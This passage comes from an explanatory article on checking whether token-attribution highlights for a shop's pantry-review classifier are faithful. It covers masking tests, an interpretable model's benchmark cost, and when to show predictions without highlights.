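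The input attributions have a weaker guarantee than the concept contributions. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the model's output when a mask replaces the token, but they calculate it with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the reference. This method runs the model on numerical blends of a word and a mask, while training used only whole words and whole masks. The scores also add up to the effect of masking all the tokens together, so an individual score may not match the effect of masking that token alone. For a short review, masking each token in turn is simpler. A 24-token pantry review needs only 24 extra runs, which give the exact effect of masking each token alone.

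Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This is encouraging, but differences in training data and compute make it hard to isolate how much interpretability reduces performance. In smaller, more controlled experiments, Madsen and colleagues found that this reduction did not grow with scale.

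To switch to such a model, the shop would have to replace its classifier and test the new one on pantry reviews. It can apply the agreement condition to its current classifier by checking whether attribution scores predict how the output changes when it masks words in pantry reviews.

### When to offer no explanation

The shop should show predictions without highlights if no method clearly beats random at the highlight length staff will see, or if the leading method fails when the shop removes words differently. Highlights that are no better than random take time to read and may give staff unwarranted confidence. A failed planted-feature check is also a reason to withhold highlights, provided the copy of the classifier did rely on the planted tokens.

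If a customer asks whether one word changed the prediction, the shop needs to rerun the classifier without that word rather than compute an attribution. If the classifier is too inaccurate on pantry reviews to be useful, the shop should stop using it there, because explaining its predictions won't make them more accurate.

A method that passes on average can still fail on a particular review. To check each highlight, the shop could compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing each of 50 random sets of the same number of words. It would show the highlight only if removing it lowered the model's confidence more than removing at least 48 of the random sets did. If there are no ties, a randomly chosen highlight would pass about 6% of the time (3 chances in 51). The check takes about 50 extra runs per review, so the shop might use it only for predictions with serious consequences.

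When a highlight fails, the interface should show that no reliable explanation is available, so staff don't mistake the missing highlight for a technical fault. If staff can't responsibly act on the prediction without an explanation, someone should read the review and decide without the classifier.
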